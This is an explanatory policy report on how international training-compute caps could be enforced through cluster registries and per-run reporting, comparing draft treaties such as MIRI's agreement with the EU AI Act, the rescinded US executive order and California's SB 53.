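# Reporting permitted activities at registered AI clusters to enforce international limits on training compute

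## What a cluster registry records and what a training cap limits

A training cap is an international limit, agreed between states, on the total computation a developer may use in one training run of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A cluster registry lists the groups of AI chips where such a run could happen, with the location, size and operator declared to an international body for each. Several draft international agreements, none of them in force, combine the two so that inspectors can use the registry to find where to check for runs that exceed the cap.

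A registry lists hardware, while a cap applies to individual training runs on that hardware. The same chips can do permitted and prohibited work within one month, so the registry alone can't show whether a cluster is complying with the cap. To enforce the cap, the cluster's operator has to report its work in some form, and a verifier has to be able to check the report without relying on the operator's word.

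The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, gives the usual reasons for monitoring chips rather than data or algorithms. The most capable models need enormous amounts of computation, and by the Board's figures that amount has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large data centres are physical and comparatively easy to monitor. A state can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. One company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme would need the cooperation of few firms. The Board adds that computation is quantifiable, though counting chips is much easier than counting the computations they performed.

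### Training, use and the units of computation

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers start with more or less random values and correct them by training the model on text, which is split into tokens, each a short word or part of a word. Chips run the text through the model, compare its prediction of the next token with the actual one, calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training a large model takes trillions of tokens.

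Pre-training is the first round of training, usually the largest, and uses broad data. Post-training is any later training of an existing model. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot answers a question. A cap on training runs does not limit inference, but the same chips do all three kinds of work, and reinforcement learning includes a good deal of inference because the model has to generate the attempts.

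The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A training run's compute is measured as a total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak rate of 990 trillion FLOP/s for calculations with 16-bit numbers. An H100-equivalent is that much capacity, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. This lets a registry add up the capacity of clusters that contain different chips. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, regardless of how much computation it does. Chips never sustain their peak rate on real work, because they sometimes wait for data from memory or from one another, and long runs stop and restart. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a workload achieves, often between a third and a half for large training runs.

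### Two ways to estimate a run

The first formula starts from the hardware:

computation = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

A cluster of 1,000 H100s that trains for 30 days at 40% utilisation performs roughly 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip has a peak rate of 990 trillion FLOP/s, so the cluster's peak rate is 9.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it achieves 3.96 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, over about 2.59 million seconds. The cluster also uses 720,000 chip-hours, and it would use the same number at 20% utilisation while doing half the arithmetic.

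A verifier can obtain most of the inputs without much help, by counting chips, looking up their peak rate and checking how much time has passed. Utilisation is harder to determine because it depends on the operator's software and on the job, and the operator knows it far better than anyone else.

The second formula starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from counting the operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how the error depends on the model's intermediate results and how it depends on the parameters. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which adds four. Inference needs only the forward pass, so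 it takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent large models are "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the formula should include only that fraction. The formula also leaves out a smaller amount of computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. For a dense model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, it gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The cluster above would finish that run in about three and a half days.

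A verifier can check the two estimates against each other because one is based on the hardware and the other on the model. Suppose the operator reports this 10-billion-parameter run, but the cluster was busy for ten days. At 40% utilisation, it would have performed 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, nearly three times what the model required. Utilisation may really have been about 14%, the operator may have started again after failed attempts, or the chips may have trained something else as well. The verifier would need other records to explain the discrepancy.

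### Three things a state might declare

A declaration is an operator's or a state's own statement about a cluster, and it can concern three different matters.

A state can declare how many chips it has, what type they are, where they are and who controls them. It can also declare how the chips are used, for instance that one building is used to serve customers and another to train models. Or it can declare individual training runs, with a per-run report that gives the run's purpose, code, data and amount of computation. The operator may file that report before the run, with an estimate of the computation, or afterwards, with the actual figure.

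In its brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computing capacity, its location, and its division between training and inference among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. It also describes a scheme for individual runs that computer scientists are discussing. A developer would notify its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. At first this would apply only to large runs. The Board considers the scheme technically feasible and does not address the politics, but it warns that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

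A numerical example shows why a cap on runs requires the third kind of declaration. It uses the same 1,000-chip cluster, an invented cap of 5 × 10²³ FLOP per run, and three ways the operator could use the cluster over the month.

| Work done in 30 days | Hardware declared | Use declared | Largest training run | Within the cap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight separate runs of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, then two idle days | 1,000 H100s | Training | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes |
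| One run for the whole month | 1,000 H100s | Training | 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| Answering customers' queries | 1,000 H100s | Inference | None | Yes |

The hardware declaration is identical in every row. A verifier can infer from it that the cluster could break the cap within about fifteen days, but not whether it did. The declaration of use separates the last row from the others, which is useful because a site would need no run reports if a verifier could be sure that it only ever does inference. But the eight small runs and the single large one both count as "training", and only the large one is a violation. Because the cap applies to individual runs, someone has to report where one run ended and the next began, and how large each was.

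The hardware declaration is still needed once run reports exist, because it supplies the total that the reports have to add up to. The cluster had 720,000 chip-hours available in the month. If the reports and the declared idle time cover 700,000, then 20,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for, enough at 40% utilisation for about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP. Checking declared work against a cluster's total capacity in this way is known as compute accounting. Without the hardware declaration there would be no total to check against, and an operator could leave a run out of the reports without creating a discrepancy.

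There is a real case against asking for this much information. The Board notes that even basic facts such as location and capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information, and that states may see verification as a security risk or as interference in their domestic affairs. A report that includes code and data discloses far more. The recipe for a training run is among a company's most valuable secrets, and the purpose of the run may be among a government's. The designer of a registry therefore has good reason to ask only for the information needed to determine whether a run stayed under the cap. How much information that requires is mostly a technical question.

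### Where matters stand in December 2026

No treaty caps the computation in a training run, and the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to such a treaty, have only recently resumed talking about AI. Their officials held a first intergovernmental dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the September 2026 summit, describes the Lima statement as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments and says the Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

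When Xi paid a state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two sides agreed to set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's version, which matches in substance, and noted that nobody had made clear what sort of incident would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give the other. This is only a small step towards a registry, which needs routine figures even when there are no incidents to report.

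Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief news summary. The phrase does not appear in China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), in which Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve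 humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these statements includes a numerical limit on training or a request that either country declare a cluster.

In the United States, the White House and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Two of the leading developers went further on 30 November.

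In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but held that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes (2026), a commentary with the same title, quotes the statement's two principles, that the limits should evolve over time and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Downes reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit of this kind applies to what a finished model can do, so enforcing it would require testing models, and a FLOP count could serve at most as a sign that a model deserves testing.

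Anthropic's chief executive published his own proposal the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It outlines legislation that would combine risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in companies with limits on development itself. The legislation would pace the most advanced work generally and set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models faster and faster. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws partly on Reuters, Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may work on improving the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The company is also delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

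Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. A waiting period is not a training cap, but verifying either requires records. To confirm the six-week delay, an outsider would have to know when a particular pre-training run began, which a list of Anthropic's chips would not show. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while maintaining export controls. This combination is awkward for a registry because a full declaration of China's clusters would show the United States how well those controls had worked.

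Nobody has operated a registry of this kind, so there is no record of violations caught or missed. The evidence is indirect and consists of draft treaty texts, domestic rules with comparable reporting duties, calculations, designs for verification protocols, hardware experiments, simulations of monitored facilities, and proposals for auditing companies. Calculations alone can sometimes rule out a scheme, and experiments can show that a measurement works on the chips tested. It is harder to predict how an operator with a strong motive to cheat would behave over several years, and informed people disagree widely even about the engineering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts' views on whether checks built into hardware could work between rival states ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

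## What the published draft agreements would make states report

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published several proposals for limiting AI development by international agreement. No government drafted any of them. Five of them differ widely on reporting, and only one, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, would require states to report individual training runs. The other four rely on hardware declarations, cloud companies' records or open research, or leave others to decide what should be reported.

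### A 2023 treaty with a cap but no run reports

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a full draft treaty in fourteen articles. Later papers credit it to Miotti and Akash Wasil. States would prohibit any AI system that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and would regulate systems above 10²¹ FLOP. The prohibition covers development, possession and use, for both military and civilian purposes, with no exception for existing models. States would also have to ban human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of computation.

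Between the two thresholds, a developer would have to show that it follows suitable safeguards, such as security requirements, third-party audits and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. National rules would govern all of this. Each state would routinely report only the amount and location of its "large concentrations" of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities". A state that suspected someone of developing a highly dangerous system would also have to tell the UN Security Council.

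These reports would show where a run above 10²⁴ FLOP could happen, but not whether one had. Miotti evidently saw this problem, because the treaty also commits states to a reporting procedure that lets outsiders verify what the declared chips are doing, and to emergency plans for stopping a run just before or just after it crosses the threshold. Those plans would work only if someone kept a running total of the run's computation. No article assigns this task, and the treaty leaves the agency that might do it to later negotiations.

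The hardware duty is also vague. "Large concentrations" is not defined by a number, and advanced hardware means chips that can be used to build a system with more than 10²¹ FLOP. A single H100 at 40% utilisation can perform that many operations in about a month, if its 16-bit operations count the same as the 32-bit operations in Miotti's definition.

### The MIRI agreement and its two versions

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) attach a reporting duty to the same figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades.

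The agreement exists in two versions. The version in Scher and colleagues' November 2025 report (the coalition text) puts a coalition in charge, governed at first by the United States and China, with a technical body to do the daily work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the web text) instead creates an international agency with a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scher and colleagues kept the coalition when they published the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026, so the coalition text is the version they currently endorse.

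Both versions have the same limits. States must prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. States must report runs above 10²² FLOP before the runs start. Smaller runs need no report or approval.

The 1,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would reach the reporting threshold in seven hours, the post-training limit in just under three days and the main cap in 29 days. Training the 10-billion-parameter model in that example took 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The MIRI agreement would allow a developer to train that model from scratch after reporting it, but would prohibit using the same amount of computation to improve an existing model.

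The state has to report even when a company does the training, so each government would need domestic rules to obtain the information from its companies. Under *Article IV* of the web text, the report must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The state must also give the agency's staff supervised access to the training data, with a log of who looked at it and protections against copying. Under the coalition text, the report must also include all the training data, but staff can read both code and data at the training site or through another secure arrangement, so neither has to leave the developer's premises. In both versions, the international body can ask for more documents and can refuse a run if it gets too little access to the data.

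The duties continue after the run starts. The international body agrees beforehand on a set of small changes the developer may make to the training procedure, and the state reports each change when it happens. On request, the state provides the finished model and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the body can order a pause. A state that discovers a run above the limits must report it and halt it.

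This is far more than a verifier would need to enforce the cap. To check a FLOP estimate, a verifier needs the size of the model, the amount of data and some evidence that both are real. Scher and colleagues also want the code because their agreement restricts research into better algorithms, which they expect to make models more capable at the same number of FLOP. In the coalition text, inspectors check that any run above 10²² FLOP uses only techniques on an approved list. A new technique in the code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. An agreement that capped computation without restricting research could require much less reporting, though it would also do less to hold back capabilities.

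The two versions have nearly opposite confidentiality rules. Under the web text, the agency "will not share information about declared training runs" unless it decides that a run violates the treaty. In that case it gives every member state enough information to determine whether a violation occurred. A state that doubts a rival's honesty would therefore have to trust the agency's reading of the rival's reports. Under the coalition text, the technical body passes information about declared runs to the United States and China so that each can do its own verification. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data away from the site, but Article IV does not specify how much the technical body may pass on. A list of dates and FLOP totals would reveal fairly little, while details of an American or Chinese company's training code would be very useful to its competitors in the other country. Scher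 and colleagues list the risk of leaks among the drawbacks of their agreement.

Both versions allow exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but they also differ on how exemptions are granted. An exemption can permit a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The web text requires a two-thirds vote of the council, or ten of its fifteen members, and nobody has a veto. Changing the threshold itself takes only a simple majority, so the council could raise it for everyone with fewer votes than it would need to exempt medical models. In the coalition text, the technical body grants exemptions, and either the United States or China can veto them.

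Exemptions complicate inspection because they depend on what a model is for. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP might be a violation or an authorised driving model, and the computation looks the same in both cases. Neither version requires the report to state a run's purpose, so the international body would have to ask for it or work it out from the code and data.

A hardware register supports the run reports. Under the coalition text, each state has 120 days to list all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, giving the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers and how they are connected. The connections matter because they determine which chips can work together on one run. The state must then update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before it moves any chips.

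Under both versions, anyone who exceeds the Article IV limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to create ASI. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the coalition text, members are entitled to respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions and, if other methods fail, with narrow cyber or military operations. Article IV has no margin for error around 10²⁴ FLOP, so an honest developer who underestimated a run's compute could fall under the same presumption as a secret weapons programme.

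MIRI does not expect states to adopt all this at once. Its *Summary* describes a path in which the United States and China would first set up secure channels between officials, disclose some information about their most important AI hardware and notify each other of major training runs in advance, with limits coming later. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles the start of that path, but they have not agreed to notify each other of training runs.

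### How low to set the limits

Many models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training when MIRI proposed the cap. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. They count 50 to 100 models above the cap as of mid-2025. People could keep using these models, many of which anyone can download, but the separate post-training limit is meant to stop developers from improving them much.

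In a post on the thresholds, MIRI explains that it would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A developer can, however, estimate a training run's FLOP before starting.

MIRI proposes such a low number mainly because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train ASI. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate the computation in a training run to the model's error when it predicts text, but that error is hard to translate into real-world abilities. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, while both are improving quickly. Given this uncertainty, MIRI thinks it is sensible to stop well short of the danger. It admits that any number is a gamble, and it is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP won't be enough to produce ASI with the methods that exist when the agreement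 takes effect.

MIRI also argues that the cap will become less strict than it looks. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and it imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after the post. After two years at that rate, matching DeepSeek-R1 would take about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the cap. MIRI thinks the recent trend is even faster. This trend is a decent reason to doubt that the cap would return the world to the models of 2023, but it also shows why MIRI needs the restrictions on research, since models below the cap would keep improving without them.

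Scher and colleagues set the reporting threshold at 10²² FLOP, high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident and low enough for inspectors to see whether algorithms were still improving despite the ban. They estimate that a cluster of 16 H100s would reach it in around a week, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. MIRI estimates that a run at the full cap would cost around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run at the reporting threshold would cost about $10,000, so governments would be reporting a good deal of ordinary academic work, including the complete training code.

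One reader of the post pointed out that MIRI's cap is "way lower" than the thresholds in existing law, which are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. The reader warned that MIRI might meet pushback for this reason, but thought that regulators' recent backtracking could instead lead people to want a stricter halt. The European and Californian thresholds bring extra duties for developers and do not ban anything, so MIRI's reporting threshold is a closer counterpart than its cap. The reporting threshold is a thousand times lower than the European one, so the gap is wider than the reader's comparison implied.

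The same reader suspected that regulators had chosen their numbers for political feasibility rather than from safety analysis. The MIRI researcher who replied agreed, and hoped the post would supply some of the missing analysis. That reply is a fair defence of the reasoning, but it doesn't make it easier to persuade anyone to accept the limits.

Another reader worried that if 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours of work for one H100, were enough for ASI, a low enough cap would be hopeless to enforce and the world would need a plan that didn't depend on one. MIRI accepts that lower limits are harder to monitor, since 1,000 chips on a 10²⁴ FLOP run attract much less notice than 100,000 chips on a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but says it gave this little weight.

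*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the training compute thresholds at which various proposals would begin regulation. They range from Miotti's 10²¹ FLOP to the 10²⁵ proposed by the campaign group PauseAI, a factor of ten thousand. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²³, and Robert Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴. Bilge would prohibit training unconditionally only above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times MIRI's cap, and MIRI describes its own figures as a best guess. For a registry, the choice of threshold mostly affects how many people have to file reports and how small a training run inspectors have to be able to detect.

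### Proposals that do without run reports

Scholefield and colleagues also recommend their own treaty, which they call conditional because it does not ban large runs in advance. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, would examine any model above a certain threshold at intervals during development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the work. The treaty does not set the threshold, so the institutes would choose it, revise it and decide how to calculate it. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. Ideally, the rules would also cover military models.

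Under this treaty, cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity, would make the routine reports. They would verify their customers' identities and tell a designated authority how much computation each customer had used, as far as they could determine. This would work reasonably well for a developer that rents its chips. A developer with its own data centres has no cloud company to report its use, and the provision does not assign the task to anyone else. A customer's total also does not show whether the customer did one large run or ten small ones. The audits would reveal these details, but an institute can only audit a run it knows about.

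Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adopts the cap from Scher and colleagues and studies how an agreement might end. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. States would then raise the cap in steps as those conditions were met. The paper takes its verification methods from other work, so it adds little on what operators should report. It does imply that the thresholds in a registry would change over time, so a training run that was prohibited one year could be permitted the next.

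Finke's draft would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This period is meant to give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts building. MIRI's agreement requires twelve months' notice, during which the coalition could act to ensure that the departing state did not keep the means to pursue ASI. Under Finke's draft, the other members would have eight months less before that state's reports stopped.

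The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published by a group of forecasters in July 2026, contains the most radical reporting proposal and the one least like a treaty. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 through a strategy called Plan A, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. All AI research becomes public, so that, to a first approximation, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. A commentary, *total research transparency would be nice*, quotes the principle as "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research". If one side objects to something, the two sides discuss it and perhaps ban it.

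Such a rule would make both a separate run report and MIRI's confidentiality clauses almost redundant. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post giving a contributor's own opinion, describes the hardware side. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

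Under Plan A, the two governments would jointly set and raise a ceiling on capabilities rather than a fixed FLOP cap, so inspectors would have to test models as well as count operations. The plan's complete openness would make it much harder to hide what a declared run is doing. Such openness would also expose every developer's trade secrets, which is presumably why nobody else has proposed it as the basis for a registry.

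### The duties compared, and what the annexes leave open

| Proposal | Who reports | What triggers a report | What it contains | Who receives it | What is banned outright |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti | States | Large concentrations of chips; suspected dangerous development | Amount and location of chips; grounds for suspicion | Unspecified international authorities; UN Security Council | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, including their use; human-level AI and ASI |
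| MIRI, web text (*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*) | States | Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | All training code and a FLOP estimate, with supervised access to data | A new international agency | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training above 10²³; ASI |
| MIRI, coalition text (Scher and colleagues) | States | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; runs above 10²² FLOP | Chip register; all training code, all data and a FLOP estimate | A technical body, which informs the United States and China | The same, plus unapproved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP |
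| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Cloud companies | Customers' use of computing capacity | Amount each customer used | A designated authority | Nothing in advance; states pause work if the risk is unacceptable |
| Finke | Left to other proposals | Left to other proposals | Left to other proposals | Left to other proposals | Runs above a cap that rises in steps |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Developers and states | All AI research; all known chips | Research, including training code; chip locations | The public; the other side's auditors | Models above a moving capability ceiling |

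Even the MIRI agreement, the most detailed of these, is not yet complete enough to implement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its numbers as guesses and leaves most details to annexes that do not yet exist in full. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, similarly left the specifics of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

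Some of the missing annexes would cover things like the exact definition of an AI chip or how to destroy old chips. The most important annex for a training cap would explain how the international body monitors a run after it has begun. Article IV requires an estimate of the run's FLOP beforehand, but not a report of the actual total afterwards. The body could request the total, or calculate it from checkpoints and the operator's records, if an annex gave it the right to those records and specified the form operators had to keep them in.

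The exemption for small runs leaves another gap. Suppose the 1,000-chip cluster spends a month on separate experiments, each just under 10²² FLOP and about seven hours long. It could complete around a hundred, using nearly all of its 720,000 chip-hours, and Article IV would not require a report on any of them. Inference needs no run report either. The agreement does oblige states to let inspectors verify what the chips in registered clusters are doing, and to shut down a facility where inspectors can't, but the inspectors would have no run reports to help them account for this cluster's month of work.

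## Advance notification or prior approval: drafts and existing rules

An agreement that requires a report for each training run also has to settle whether an operator may start training once it has filed the report (advance notification) or must wait for the international body's permission (prior approval). The operator may fill in much the same form for both. The difference matters mainly when the body does nothing, because the operator may then start under advance notification but not under prior approval.

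| Stage | Advance notification | Prior approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the run | The operator files a per-run report with an estimate of the computation | The operator files the same report, usually in more detail |
| Waiting time | None, or a fixed notice period | Until the body decides |
| The body's work before the start | Record the report and plan any monitoring | Review the report, then permit the run, refuse it or ask for changes |
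| If the body does nothing | The run goes ahead | The run does not go ahead |
| During the run | The operator reports changes, and the body steps in if it finds a breach | The operator keeps to the terms of the permission and asks before departing from them |
| After the run | The operator reports the actual computation | The same |

Under either procedure, an operator who starts a reportable run without filing breaks the rules. Inspectors who find such a run need only show that it passed the reporting threshold, which in MIRI's agreement is a hundredth of the cap. Prior approval adds a chance to stop a run before it uses any computation, but the approving body needs a staff of reviewers and takes some of the blame for the runs it approves.

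### The procedure in MIRI's two versions

The two versions of MIRI's agreement differ on this more than on almost anything else. Under the web text, published on the If Anyone Builds It site, a state reports a run before it starts, and the run counts as approved if the international agency does not respond within 30 days. The only ground for refusal that Article IV names is too little access to the data.

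The agency can also give notice that it needs more time. Article IV does not limit the number or length of these extensions. A state can appeal excessive delay to the agency's director or council, but neither has a deadline for answering.

Engineers often adjust a long run partway through, for instance by making smaller corrections to the parameters when training becomes unstable. Without the list of small changes agreed in advance, they might have to stop and apply again. The agency can order a pause on a whole class of runs, as well as the one that alarmed it, until it considers them safe.

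Article IV does not define a "small" change or a "worrisome" capability. Such gaps can last for years. The United States passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022 and four years later still had not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Whether the 30-day rule amounts to notification or approval depends on the agency. If the agency is overworked or indifferent and doesn't respond, the run can go ahead, and the state has in effect given a month's notice. If the agency wants to stop a run, it can keep extending the review so that the run never starts. MIRI seems to think of the procedure as approval, because the "presumption of approval" for exempted activities would add little if ordinary reports routinely went through.

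The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a similar default in a proposed US framework. Under that proposal, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) must evaluate a model before release but can't block the release, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses its deadline. The Institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. MIRI's proposed agency would be in a stronger position because it can extend its own deadline. It could automatically send an extension notice for every report, so that no run would start without a decision.

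The coalition text by Scher and colleagues requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the training facility. Either inspector can withhold approval or demand changes. The text has no 30-day rule, and Article IV sets the inspectors no deadline, so a failure to respond counts as refusal.

This is a very strict form of prior approval. It gives the United States and China a veto over each other's medium-sized training runs and over everyone else's. A Chinese inspector could hold up a run at an American university, and vice versa. Fear of retaliation might keep both sides reasonable, but an unrelated dispute could also halt training in both countries.

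Under the coalition text, the head of the technical body can also change the thresholds immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would pose a security risk. A run that needed no permission when it started might need it a week later, and Article IV has no rule for runs already in progress.

### Reporting without permission in the United States and the European Union

No state has tried MIRI's procedure, but the United States briefly required companies to report large training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about ongoing or planned training of models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to describe how they protected the training and the finished model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³.

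The order also required companies to report the location and capacity of any cluster with a peak rate of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would need 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The order paired hardware declarations with reports on training runs, as a treaty registry would, but it did not require anyone to get permission to train.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify the department of any covered run or cluster that it had or planned within six months, and answer the department's questions within 30 days. Because of the six-month outlook, the department would usually have heard of a run before it began. But a company with 100,000 H100s could have decided on a run just after filing and finished it before its next report was due.

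The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The episode shows how officials would write a notification duty, but there is little public evidence of how accurate the companies' reports were.

The EU's AI Act already imposes a duty of this kind. A developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The notice is due without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk", and the developer must then test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and continue training while the Commission considers the argument.

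Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they normally know roughly how large a run will be, and under the Commission's guidelines they should estimate its size before pre-training starts. But the two-week deadline for notification can still fall after a run has crossed the threshold. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days at 40% utilisation, so a developer that settled the run's size only on the day it began could lawfully notify the Commission eleven days after crossing the threshold. Such a delay matters little in the EU, where crossing the threshold only brings further duties, but under a training cap crossing it would be the violation, so developers would have to give notice before starting the run.

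Under the Act's timetable, the duty has applied since August 2025 and the Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2025. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes. Rivals negotiating a training cap would find that exclusion hard to accept, since a military training run could use the same chips and exceed the same limit.

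### American laws and bills that act at release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They do not have to tell the state when training begins, but they must publish a report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

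*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as based on the same three elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In 2024, California came closer to regulating the start of training with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before they began training it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

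OpenAI supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but federal proposals since then have mostly concerned finished models. In 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test models above a compute threshold before developers could market them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have let the federal government block models and overridden state AI laws.

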